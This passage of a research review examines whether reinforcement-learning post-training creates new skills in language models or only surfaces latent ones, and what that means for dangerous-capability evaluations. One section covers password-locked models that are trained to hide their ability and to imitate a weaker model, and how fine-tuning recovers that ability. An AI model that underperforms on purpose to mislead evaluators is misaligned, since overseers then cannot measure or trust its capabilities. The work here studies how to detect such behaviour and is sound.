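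Yue and colleagues attribute the limit to current RL methods. A language model can write so many different texts that it finds rewards only by staying close to what pre-training made likely, which also keeps it from exploring unfamiliar solutions. The researchers suggest that better exploration, larger training runs and agents that interact with an environment over many rounds could overcome the limit.

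### What RL changes inside a response

If RL mainly steers a model toward skills it already has, a few changes at the right points in a response should produce most of the gain. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), using Qwen3-4B-Base and 120 AIME problems. The model solved 10.0% of the problems at the first attempt before RL and 19.3% after. They then had the base model write the solutions, inserting the RL-trained model's choice only where the two models' preferred next tokens differed, at about 4% of positions. This hybrid solved 18.4%, recovering about nine-tenths of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain.

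These results fit the elicitation account but count against its simplest form. If the base model already ranked the right solutions highest, making it favour its most likely responses more strongly would be enough to reproduce the gain from RL. Zhang and colleagues tried this and found no consistent benefit on AIME, though it recovered roughly a fifth to a quarter of the gain on the easier MATH-500. Inserting the RL-trained model's reflective words, such as "Wait", by fixed rules cut accuracy by more than half. The benefit of RL came from making the right choice in a particular context, and the base model often did not rank that choice highest.

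At 256 attempts, the base and RL-trained models both scored about 61%, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The hybrid scored 67.5%. Its lead over the RL-trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not show that RL created new lines of reasoning. The result does show that someone with both versions of a model can combine them and may solve more problems than with the RL-trained one alone, though this requires running both at every step.

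In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) found a similar concentration in Qwen3-14B. Half of the total change fell on the 5% of tokens where the base model's predictions were least certain. On 30 mathematics problems, RL raised first-attempt success by 2.1 points, while the number of problems solved within 64 attempts fell from 20 to 19. That drop is far too small to establish that RL narrowed the model's abilities. Verma still cancelled a planned longer run because of the result, but acknowledged that a different recipe for prolonged RL might expand what a model can do.

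Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for changes in a model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable in the text. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a short RL run mainly strengthened features for arithmetic signs, breaks between steps and the markers around formulas. When they artificially strengthened the same features in the starting model, its score rose from 5% to 19%, about as high as after RL. But that score counted only answers in the required format. When they ignored the format, accuracy changed far less, so much of the apparent improvement came from putting answers in a form the grader could read.

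Du and colleagues also examined 29 GSM8K problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This is only weak support for the elicitation account, because the problems were not near the limit of the model's ability. Du and colleagues had picked them because the model's single most likely answer was wrong, but with ordinary sampling it already solved them 23.5% of the time on the first attempt. When they trained the first model for 2,000 more steps, its accuracy without the wrapper requirement rose from 30% to 41%, which they regard as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

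*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), a narrower study of arithmetic, found that RL changed the probabilities of the model's final outputs but not its internal representation of reasoning errors.

### Why coverage can stay flat

A model learns from RL only when it succeeds. If it solves a problem 1% of the time and gets eight attempts, it has a 92% chance of failing all eight, which leaves no correct solution to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps shifting its probabilities. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* identifies these rarely solved problems as the ones a model is most likely to stop solving after RL, and recommends keeping the model close to its original behaviour on them.

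A flat total can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through ordinary RL. The model learned to solve some problems that it had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving others that it used to solve. Part of this change could be luck, since a model may fail a very hard problem in one set of 256 attempts and solve it in the next without any training. Luck less convincingly explains why, when the model was trained only on problems where all eight of its initial attempts had failed, its score at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The totals that Yue and colleagues report are therefore compatible with RL adding some new solutions while losing old ones.

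The effect of RL also depends on what the model learned just before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that when a model had already learned from worked solutions to the same questions, RL only sharpened it, making it more reliable at what it could already do. When the researchers applied RL directly to a pre-training checkpoint, success rose at both 1 and 32 attempts. They suggest that the model trained on worked solutions had little left to discover. But 32 attempts may be too few to contradict Yue and colleagues, whose base models sometimes needed more than a hundred to match the RL-trained models.

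### From mathematics problems to dangerous skills

The later studies address some of the objections to Yue and colleagues. The pattern also appears in the newer Qwen3 models, so it is not limited to one generation. Zhang and colleagues tried three temperatures for the RL-trained model, but none raised its coverage to that of their hybrid. Lucky guesses have not been fully ruled out as an explanation in mathematics.

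None of these studies tested a model near the frontier. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, most had 14 billion or fewer, and nearly all came from the Qwen family. The training runs typically lasted a few hundred steps. It is unclear how longer training would change the results, since coverage fell with more steps in Yue and colleagues' run while reasoning improved in Du and colleagues'. Other researchers report clearer expansion of capabilities from longer or staged training, so the short runs weaken any general claim.

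A bigger problem for safety evaluation is that some dangerous tasks are hard to grade. An evaluator can sample a model 256 times on a mathematics problem or a software exploit and have a computer identify the successful attempts. Nobody can cheaply grade 256 plans to produce a pathogen, so a good one may go unnoticed. Even if post-training added no new biology skills, evaluators often couldn't measure the latent skills it might surface.

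### Recovering a skill that researchers hid

An evaluator can also try to surface a hidden skill by fine-tuning the model before testing it. To find out how well this works, researchers need a model whose hidden skill they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained each one to perform well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the good performance without the password.

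Recovering the hidden performance took little data. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one carries less information. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when Greenblatt and colleagues had locked them with different passwords.

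Recovery sometimes failed. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than the weaker model but often far below its own hidden ability, and more examples did not help. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, for which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude. Performance also fell short on a task of explaining errors in code, probably because the model could not imitate the reference explanations well.

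Without good examples to train on, RL that rewarded correct answers still recovered most of the hidden skill in programming. It worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating one that almost never solved the problems, and it recovered nothing from a model locked to produce random tokens. An evaluator may face the same difficulty with a dangerous skill that exceeds human ability, because no person can write good examples and the model may not succeed often enough for RL to start working.

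Other teams have since tried different ways to recover hidden skills. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) locked models with passwords and compared several methods. According to their summary, fine-tuning worked best, a few examples in the prompt worked fairly well, and adjusting the model's internal activity did not. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) revisits that last result. Its method, which copies selected internal values from an honest reference, recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance in eleven models with up to 32 billion parameters, about as much as fine-tuning did.

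Locks that researchers add by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with tiny models trained from scratch to hide a skill. Unlocking those took two to four times as much data as unlocking the fine-tuned models, still a small amount. But a natural latent skill may be harder to bring out. In most of the main experiments, the locked model learned to imitate a version specially trained for the task whenever the password appeared, which may have made the hidden skill unusually easy to recover.

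Teaching a model something it does not know can take far more data than surfacing a skill it already has. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) tried to get Llama 3 8B to answer questions about 265 obscure articles and books without looking at them. Further training on the texts, about 1.3 million tokens, made the model slightly worse. Yang then had GPT-4 write 455 million tokens of new text about their contents, and training on that raised accuracy on four-option questions from 39.5% to 56.2%. The comparison with password-locked models is loose because factual knowledge differs from skill, but the gap between one good example and hundreds of millions of tokens is very large.

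An evaluator who has good examples can therefore guard against many hidden skills with little effort. Password-locked models provide much less evidence about what a large training run could add. Greenblatt and colleagues built them to test whether fine-tuning finds abilities that some prompt could already bring out, and they warn that tools and further fine-tuning can give a model abilities beyond these.

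## What is the evidence that post-training adds new skills?

The clearest evidence comes from controlled experiments on small models. In several of them, a model failed a task in dozens or hundreds of attempts, then solved it reliably after RL. Rewarding only complete success was rarely enough, because a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Researchers usually had to add help such as partial credit, easier tasks or a few worked solutions.

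### A puzzle language absent from pre-training

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for a skill that a model could not have picked up in pre-training. They created a small programming language based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape each robot carries. A program can remove a colour from the front of a tape, take a next step that depends on that colour, and add a colour to the end. They wrote new puzzles, and solutions to the original game survived online only as pictures. In their main experiment, part of a benchmark called DELTA, each program had to accept only tapes that contained a particular pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

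The experiment used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model that had already had some post-training. It failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles. Those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about one in 4,000.

RL with a pass/fail reward got nowhere either. The algorithm was GRPO, which Yue and colleagues had also used. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its weight in the update is

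$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group of attempts at the same problem and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. If every attempt fails, all the weights are zero (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate how often this happens. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ and makes $G$ attempts, the chance that the group contains both a success and a failure is

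$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

which is roughly $Gp$ when $p$ is small. With one success in 100,000 attempts and 16 attempts per problem, only about one group in 6,000 would teach the model anything.

Sun and colleagues therefore began with partial credit, rewarding the model for the share of test tapes that each program handled correctly. Performance improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no program passing every test. They then switched to the pass/fail reward, starting from the partly trained model. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs were fully correct. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the finished model solved essentially all the test puzzles. Researchers call such a sudden jump after a long plateau "grokking". At 48 puzzles per step and 16 attempts per puzzle, the plateau alone took about 350,000 attempts. Anyone who had stopped the run after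 400 steps would have concluded that the training had failed.

This is good evidence of a new skill, since neither repeated attempts nor RL with the pass/fail reward, which made 768 attempts at every step, had revealed it. Li and Liu's definition would count it as creation, because partial credit got the model past a barrier when more attempts had not. But the skill is narrow. The training and test puzzles came from the same template, so the model may have learned a single procedure. It probably also had some of the component skills already, since ordinary programming often involves finding patterns in strings.

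Easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but the kind of puzzle mattered. Sun and colleagues gave a model some basic practice, then trained one copy on puzzles about repeating colour patterns and another on puzzles that treat the tape as a binary number. The two kinds were about equally hard for existing models, but only the copy trained on colour patterns went on to master the target puzzles. On a harder family of puzzles, even with partial credit, the share of tests passed rose a little and then stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution.

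### How far the learned skills transferred

To test transfer, Sun and colleagues used a different task, in which the model writes a program that simulates balls bouncing in a container and reports their exact positions at a given time. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on 6,000 basic problems, each with one complication, such as gravity or a rotating container.

| Test after RL | Fully correct programs |
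|---|---|
| New problems at the trained difficulty | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | Under 10% |
| Unseen combinations of trained complications | 60–70% |
| Different kinds of motion, such as a ball that repeats its path exactly | Near zero |

Before RL, the model solved some of the basic problems but almost none of the combined ones, so these figures show how far training can extend a skill that a model partly has. The puzzle skill started from nothing, so the figures don't show how far it would transfer.

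Models were less successful at combining skills in *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier mathematics benchmark. Models trained with RL on separate skills often solved more than 69% of problems that needed one skill, but usually failed when a problem needed two. Their accuracy also stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because a model can join two pieces of code without inventing a new line of reasoning. Attack software assembled from separate tools may resemble the simulations more than the mathematics problems, though neither study tested this.

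### Agents that chain searches

Zhai and colleagues tested whether RL expands what an agent can do, using their measure PASS@(k,T), which limits both the number of runs and the rounds of interaction in each. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by RL and another by imitation of an expert's searches, both on the same 200 questions. Half the questions asked for a comparison between two things, and half required a chain of two searches. The table shows how many test problems, out of 100 of each kind, each version solved at least once in 64 runs. Agents could search up to five times per run, except in mathematics.

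| Test problems | Before training | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chained searches | 77 | 81 (5 gained, 1 lost) | 73 (3 gained, 7 lost) |
| Comparisons | 82 | 86 (5 gained, 1 lost) | 85 (5 gained, 2 lost) |
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 (3 gained, 3 lost) | 89 (5 gained, none lost) |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expands an agent's abilities on chained searches. Their RL-trained agent did slightly worse than the original on a single run (34% against 36%) but moved ahead as the number of runs grew, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues saw in mathematics. They also found that in each of the five problems gained through RL, the original agent had found the first fact but failed to turn it into the right second search.

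A net gain of four problems is weak evidence. If each of the six problems that changed had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Imitating searches apparently raised the mathematics count by five, for no obvious reason. A version of the RL-trained agent saved 150 steps before the end of training solved 78 of the chained questions, just one more than the original. Zhai and colleagues trained only one model in this way.

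The paper argues that its results are not due to chance, because resampling the data gives a range of 2 to 8 problems for gains and 1 to 5 for losses, and neither range includes zero. But even two identical agents would show some gains and some losses, so the relevant test is whether gains exceed losses, and the two ranges overlap.

The difference between RL and imitation is more convincing. On the chained questions, the RL-trained agent solved nine problems that the imitating agent missed, and missed only one that the imitating agent solved. A split that uneven would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Imitation also made the agent's searches much less varied. In 64 runs at a question, the original agent tried about 40 different sequences of searches on average, the RL-trained agent about 45 and the imitating agent about 15. The expert examples may partly explain these results, because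 they contained searches for the exact titles of the right paragraphs, which an agent facing a new question may not know. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well imitation works with better examples.

Even if the gain from RL is real, Zhai and colleagues attribute it to "reweighting", meaning that RL favoured strategies the agent already used occasionally. The original agent might therefore have solved some of the problems it solved only after RL if it had been given more than 64 runs.

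### Does RL teach a model to combine skills?

Many dangerous tasks consist of steps that a model can perform separately but has never combined. One of the most important questions in the dispute is therefore whether RL can teach a model to combine them, and experiments have produced conflicting results.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the most optimistic result in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They first taught a model what various functions do to a string of text, then used RL to train it on problems that apply one function to the output of another. The model learned to handle combinations it had not seen, including those of more than two functions. The ability to combine skills also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's individual skills. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data had none of these effects.

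Whether RL taught the model to combine skills depended on the training problems. Yuan and colleagues found that RL on single functions made the model very good at those functions but did not teach it to combine them, while RL on even simple combinations did. This fits with *OMEGA*, which trained on separate skills and found little ability to combine them, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that training on single skills may not be enough for combined tasks, whereas training on combined tasks also improves the single skills.

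Later experiments found that RL could fail even when the training problems required combining skills. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to do arithmetic in an unfamiliar number system with made-up labels in place of digits. They then trained it with RL on chains of three to five problems, in which each problem depended on the previous answer. When the fine-tuning had included chains of two, RL substantially improved performance on the longer chains. When it had included only single problems, RL brought no improvement, even though the model had the individual skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge the tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings and conclude that, in their setting, RL did not teach the model to combine skills from scratch.

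Qu ran a similar test with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Qu taught three small models both operations until they performed each almost perfectly, then trained them with RL on problems that required two to four operations in sequence. Before RL, some copies of the models received 100 or 300 worked examples of such sequences. The table gives first-attempt success on 150 new problems before and after RL.

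| Model | No worked examples | 100 worked examples | 300 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6% → 45% | 75% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 5% → 31% | 19% → 87% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 48% | 55% → 98% | 96% → 99% |

The two Qwen models knew both operations but made no progress until they were given 100 examples, after which they improved a great deal. In these cases, RL did more than make known solutions more reliable. After the 100 examples, Qwen3-1.7B solved 18% of the problems within 64 attempts, and RL raised this to 48%.

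Gemma probably needed no examples because of the rare successes that Qu later found on its training problems. If Gemma solved each of those problems only once, it succeeded about once in 20,000 attempts, which was enough for RL to build on. The Qwen models received the same training but did not improve, probably because they succeeded even more rarely or not at all.

The same explanation may reconcile the studies. Yuan and colleagues included simple combinations in RL, which their model could perhaps sometimes solve by luck, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started RL at chains of three. But starting difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because Qu's problems included sequences of just two operations. The starting model matters too. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) note that Yuan and colleagues started from a large pre-trained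 model, which may already have had some ability to combine skills.

Once a model can combine skills, RL often extends that ability. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to one feeds into the other. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs solved 69% of three-part problems. The same model trained on the original problems already solved 40%, so the gain is better evidence of greater reliability than of a new skill. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. RL alone taught a model to handle more numbers and new forms of expression, but the model learned balanced expressions first and remained weak at some lopsided ones. This suggests that how hard a combination is to learn depends on its structure as well as its length.

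### Building shortcuts from known steps

To address doubt about what a model had already learned in pre-training, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on data they generated themselves. The model learned to replace short strings of symbols with single symbols, one rule at a time. RL then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right final symbol within 256 tokens. On harder problems, the step-by-step solution did not fit within that limit, so the model had to find a shorter one.

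Before RL, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts at each problem. After RL, it solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts, although RL had included only the three easier levels. Abdulsalam and colleagues checked every step the model wrote against the known rules. At first, RL made the model better at applying single rules. Thousands of updates later, the model began to merge several rules into one valid step, and it reused these shortcuts on new problems.

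The easier problems in the training mix gave RL its first successes, but pre-training also mattered. Models developed the shortcuts only if their pre-training data contained several reductions in a row. When Abdulsalam and colleagues kept the number of reductions about the same but scattered them so that they rarely followed one another, the shortcuts largely failed to appear.

They also compared RL with fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts. The fine-tuned model improved faster at first but soon levelled off. It learned to copy every step of a successful attempt, including invalid steps that happened not to prevent success. RL also used failed attempts, so it discouraged steps that appeared more often in failures than in successes.

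The results were similar in a version of the experiment where Qwen3-4B simplified logic circuits. Before RL, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose full solution fitted within the output limit, but few of those with longer solutions, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. It also used one type of shortcut that neither its worked examples nor its RL problems had required.

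These are convincing examples of new procedures, but the output limit created much of the difficulty. With a higher limit, the original model might have solved many of the longer circuits one step at a time. An evaluator could therefore have found some of this ability by raising the limit, without further training.

### A few solutions from a stronger model

Cai and colleagues tried to teach models to solve mathematics problems that the models had failed 256 times. In each of three rounds, they first had the model attempt the training problems repeatedly and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed to solve them. They then chose problems near the limit of the model's ability, fine-tuned it on 20 to 43 solutions written by a teacher model, and finished with ordinary GRPO.

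Across five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised the average share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points. Ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had never solved, but they failed to solve 38 that the starting models had solved.

Some of this gain may have come from overcoming a problem with the test setup. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored only 20% at the first attempt on MATH500, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 50%. After training, Qwen3-8B scored higher at 256 attempts with ordinary RL than with the new method on two of the three benchmarks. An unsuitable answer format or output limit could explain such low starting scores, and either kind of training might have corrected for it. The problem counts also do not match the published percentages for every model. For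 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply that 53 problems were unsolved at the start, but the paper reports 86.

Cai and colleagues did not report results for a model fine-tuned on the teacher's solutions without RL, so their comparison does not show how much the solutions and RL each contributed. Yue and colleagues had found that distillation from a stronger model can expand the range of problems a student model solves, so the teacher's solutions may have supplied the new ideas and RL may have trained the student to use them reliably. The method used notably few solutions, at most about 100 per model over all three rounds.

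### What new skills have required

The studies solved the problem of missing successes in different ways:

| Study | Starting point | What gave RL something to reinforce |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | No success in 128 attempts per puzzle | Partial credit, or practice on closely related puzzles |
| Zhai and colleagues | Success on 77 of 100 chained questions within 64 runs | Occasional successes on the training questions |
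| Yuan and colleagues | Individual functions known | Simple combinations among the RL problems |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Individual problem types known | Worked examples of two-part chains |
| Qu | No success in 64 attempts per problem | 100–300 worked examples, or rare lucky successes |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues | No success in 1,024 attempts at the hardest levels | Easier problems in the same training run |
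| Cai and colleagues | Many problems unsolved in 256 attempts | 20–43 teacher solutions per round |

In nearly all of these cases, the model already had the component skills or learned them before RL began. Where a component was missing, RL did not add it. Qu's models that had learned only one of the two operations never solved a problem, before or after RL, until they were given 300 worked examples that used the other. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught some models to solve problems only by working forwards and others only by working backwards. Neither group developed the missing method during RL, and their scores levelled off at about 60% and 50%. Models taught both methods quickly learned when to use each and reached at least 95%.

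Models learn component skills mainly from pre-training or fine-tuning data. For an unusual skill, someone has to find or write suitable material, and the experiment with scattered reductions suggests that the material should show the steps in sequence.

Partial credit requires a grader that can recognise progress. For software, a developer can often write tests that a computer can run millions of times. Sun and colleagues expect simulators, proof checkers and detailed marking schemes to do the same for mathematics and science. But someone must know which intermediate results count as progress, and in laboratory work that usually takes an expert.

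Designing staged tasks also requires judgement. A computer can sort problems by how often a model solves them, as Cai and colleagues did, but difficulty matters without being the only thing that does. Sun and colleagues tested two practice sets that were about equally difficult, and only one helped. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained their backward-working models on problems no longer than those in fine-tuning, their success rate on longer problems of the type that suited the method fell from 39% to 26%. Training on the longer problems raised it to 96%.

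Demonstrations and teacher solutions depend most directly on expertise. The experiments needed only dozens or hundreds of them, so for simple tasks it was harder to get good examples than to get enough of them. If no available model has the skill, the developer cannot use distillation and needs people who can perform the task.

Computation can replace some of this help. If a model succeeds once in 20,000 attempts, a developer can let it keep trying until it succeeds, as long as a computer can check the results. At one success in a billion, a worked example would probably cost much less than more attempts. Computation also got Sun and colleagues' model through its long plateau, but only after partial credit had given it a start.

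## How large are the gains from post-training a fixed model?

Measured gains range from nothing to several times the starting score. They tend to be largest when the model has had little training for the task, and smaller when a competent developer has already trained it for that task. Almost all the figures come from harmless tasks, mainly mathematics and programming. Many also rely on a guess about which earlier model a newer one was built from, because companies often don't disclose this.

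### Converting points into compute

Seven extra points on a mathematics test and seven on a coding test may be very different achievements. To compare them, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match it. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ reaches a certain score with the help of some enhancement. If the same kind of model would need compute $C'$ to reach that score without help, then

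$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Say that ten times the training compute adds 10 points on a test. An enhancement that adds 7 points is then worth $10^{7/10}$, or about five times the compute, and one that adds 20 points is worth a hundred times. In general, if a tenfold increase adds $b$ points and the enhancement adds $g$, the gain is

$$\text{CEG} = 10^{g/b}$$

as long as scores keep rising at the same rate over that range.

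This unit can make a modest improvement look enormous. If ten times the compute added only 2 points, the same 7-point improvement would be equivalent to more than 3,000 times the compute. A similar effect probably explains the largest instruction-following figure that Davidson and colleagues give, a gain of over 3,900 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Making a raw model bigger does little to improve how well it follows instructions, so matching that training through size alone would take a huge amount of compute. On some other language benchmarks, the same training was equivalent to over 130 times the compute, and on many it brought no gain.

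The gain can also change with model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats it as a function of compute, so any single figure is valid only at the scale where it was measured. Davidson and colleagues took the figure for each technique at the scale its inventors had used, and they note that step-by-step prompting, for example, usually helps larger models more.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) surveys "post-training enhancements", a category that covers prompting, scaffolding and ways of choosing among several answers as well as post-training. Matching the improvement from most of these enhancements would take more than five times the training compute, and for some it would take more than twenty times. When an enhancement required fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training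 compute.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training cost | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | Over 13 on one question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
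| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on one mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned technical text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier. Current models already have tool use and step-by-step reasoning built in, so adding them again would not produce the same gains. Davidson and colleagues drew their estimates from published results and ran no experiments of their own. They mostly looked for cases in which a small enhanced model beat a larger plain one, which gives a lower limit on the gain. The tool-using model in the first row had 6.7 billion parameters and beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train. That comparison assumes that models from different developers follow the same relationship between training compute and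 performance. Techniques that failed are also less likely to have been published. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate and more in the overall picture, but could not say how much several enhancements would add when combined.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

Holding the base model fixed gives a cleaner measure of the gain. METR (formerly ARC Evals), an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this in 2024 with several versions of GPT-4. It left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably had a different base. METR tested the models on 195 moderately easy tasks, such as building a small web service, repairing a broken server or answering hard science questions using the web.

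| Version of GPT-4 | Agent built around it | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Simple, with an example of agent behaviour in the prompt | 5% (±2) |
| June 2023 release | Simple | 30% (±6) |
| June 2023 release | More tools, better prompts, and a trained reward model that picks the best of eight possible actions at each step | 38% (±6) |

OpenAI's post-training raised the score about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's most elaborate agent. METR's own additions raised it another 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before testing it. It also tentatively suggested that once someone has done this well, large further gains are hard to get.

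METR gave reasons why these figures might be too high. It had picked tasks on which it expected its agents to differ, and kept some types of task only if an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo succeeded at least once. It had also spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt.

The figures might equally be too low. The tasks were not dangerous, and dangerous tasks may be less like those OpenAI had already trained for, which would leave more easy gains. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered only supervised fine-tuning. It also did not try obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the acting model on human demonstrations. Because it skipped that fine-tuning, the 8 points measure the effect of better tools, prompts and selection among actions, and are little evidence of what further training of the agent itself would have added.

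METR was right to worry about its base-model prompt. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) got base models to work as agents by having them continue a written log of the work, without a chat format. On a sample of 100 software-repair tasks, a Qwen base model solved 4% when it had to write everything in JSON, a strict data format, and 33% in the best format they tried. An evaluator who used only JSON would have credited post-training with almost 30 percentage points that a better prompt could achieve.

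Qin and colleagues used the better format to test two models before and after post-training. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real open-source software.

| Model | Base, one attempt | Base, eight attempts | Post-trained, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2% | 56.2% | 49.4% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | 59.4% | 74.0% |

For Qwen, eight attempts with the base model solved more tasks than one attempt with the finished model, so an evaluator could have anticipated a gain this size by testing the base model repeatedly. For MiMo, the same method would have greatly underestimated the gain. Post-training made both models about twice as likely to revise their code properly after a failed test, and the share of MiMo's runs that ended without any change to the code fell from 35% to 2%. Qin and colleagues infer that the base models already had much of the working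 routine but carried it out unreliably.

The comparison is rough, as the researchers acknowledge. Each base-model run began with three steps taken from an instruction-tuned model, which could point the base model to the right files, while the post-trained models worked in an ordinary scaffold from the start.

Part of the gain may also have moved into pre-training. Qin and colleagues found that their own model's success rate rose from 10% to 27% during the stage of pre-training that first included records of agents at work. The same stage also introduced longer training texts, which may account for some of the increase. Even so, a base model from 2026 may already have many of the skills that OpenAI had to add to GPT-4 through post-training, and a small gain from post-training can mean that the developer trained the skill earlier.

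### Reasoning models and longer thinking

The next large improvement came from training models to reason at length before they answer, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI, a research group, estimated its size in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They plotted the benchmark scores of GPT models against pre-training compute, fitted an S-shaped curve, and used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match the reasoning models.

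On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1 improved on GPT-4o by about as much as a ninefold increase in training compute would have. Estimates for other tests and for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The post-training probably took less than 20% more compute. Roughly one benchmark in ten showed essentially no improvement. Creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken barely improved, perhaps because their answers are harder to check or because developers had put less work into them.

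These estimates depend on matching each reasoning model to the model it was built on. Epoch AI assumed that o1 and o3 were both built on GPT-4o, though it considered GPT-4.1 a real possibility for o3. It also treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, because Anthropic had described the newer model without extended thinking as an upgraded version of the older one. If the newer models also had better bases, the estimates overstate the gain from reasoning training. The estimates could also be too low, because the GPT models on the curve improved through better methods as well as more compute. This makes the effect of compute look larger than it was and the gain from reasoning look smaller.

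A reasoning model also does far more computation on each question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI used it to separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking longer. The two contributed about equally. If the total gain was a factor of 10, each accounted for a factor of about 3.

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford interprets the same data differently in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and Epoch AI's split attributes the benefit of those extra tokens to training. When Ord compares the two models at equal output length, the older model falls only slightly below the newer one's trend, and most of the improvement comes from chains of reasoning about 30 times as long.

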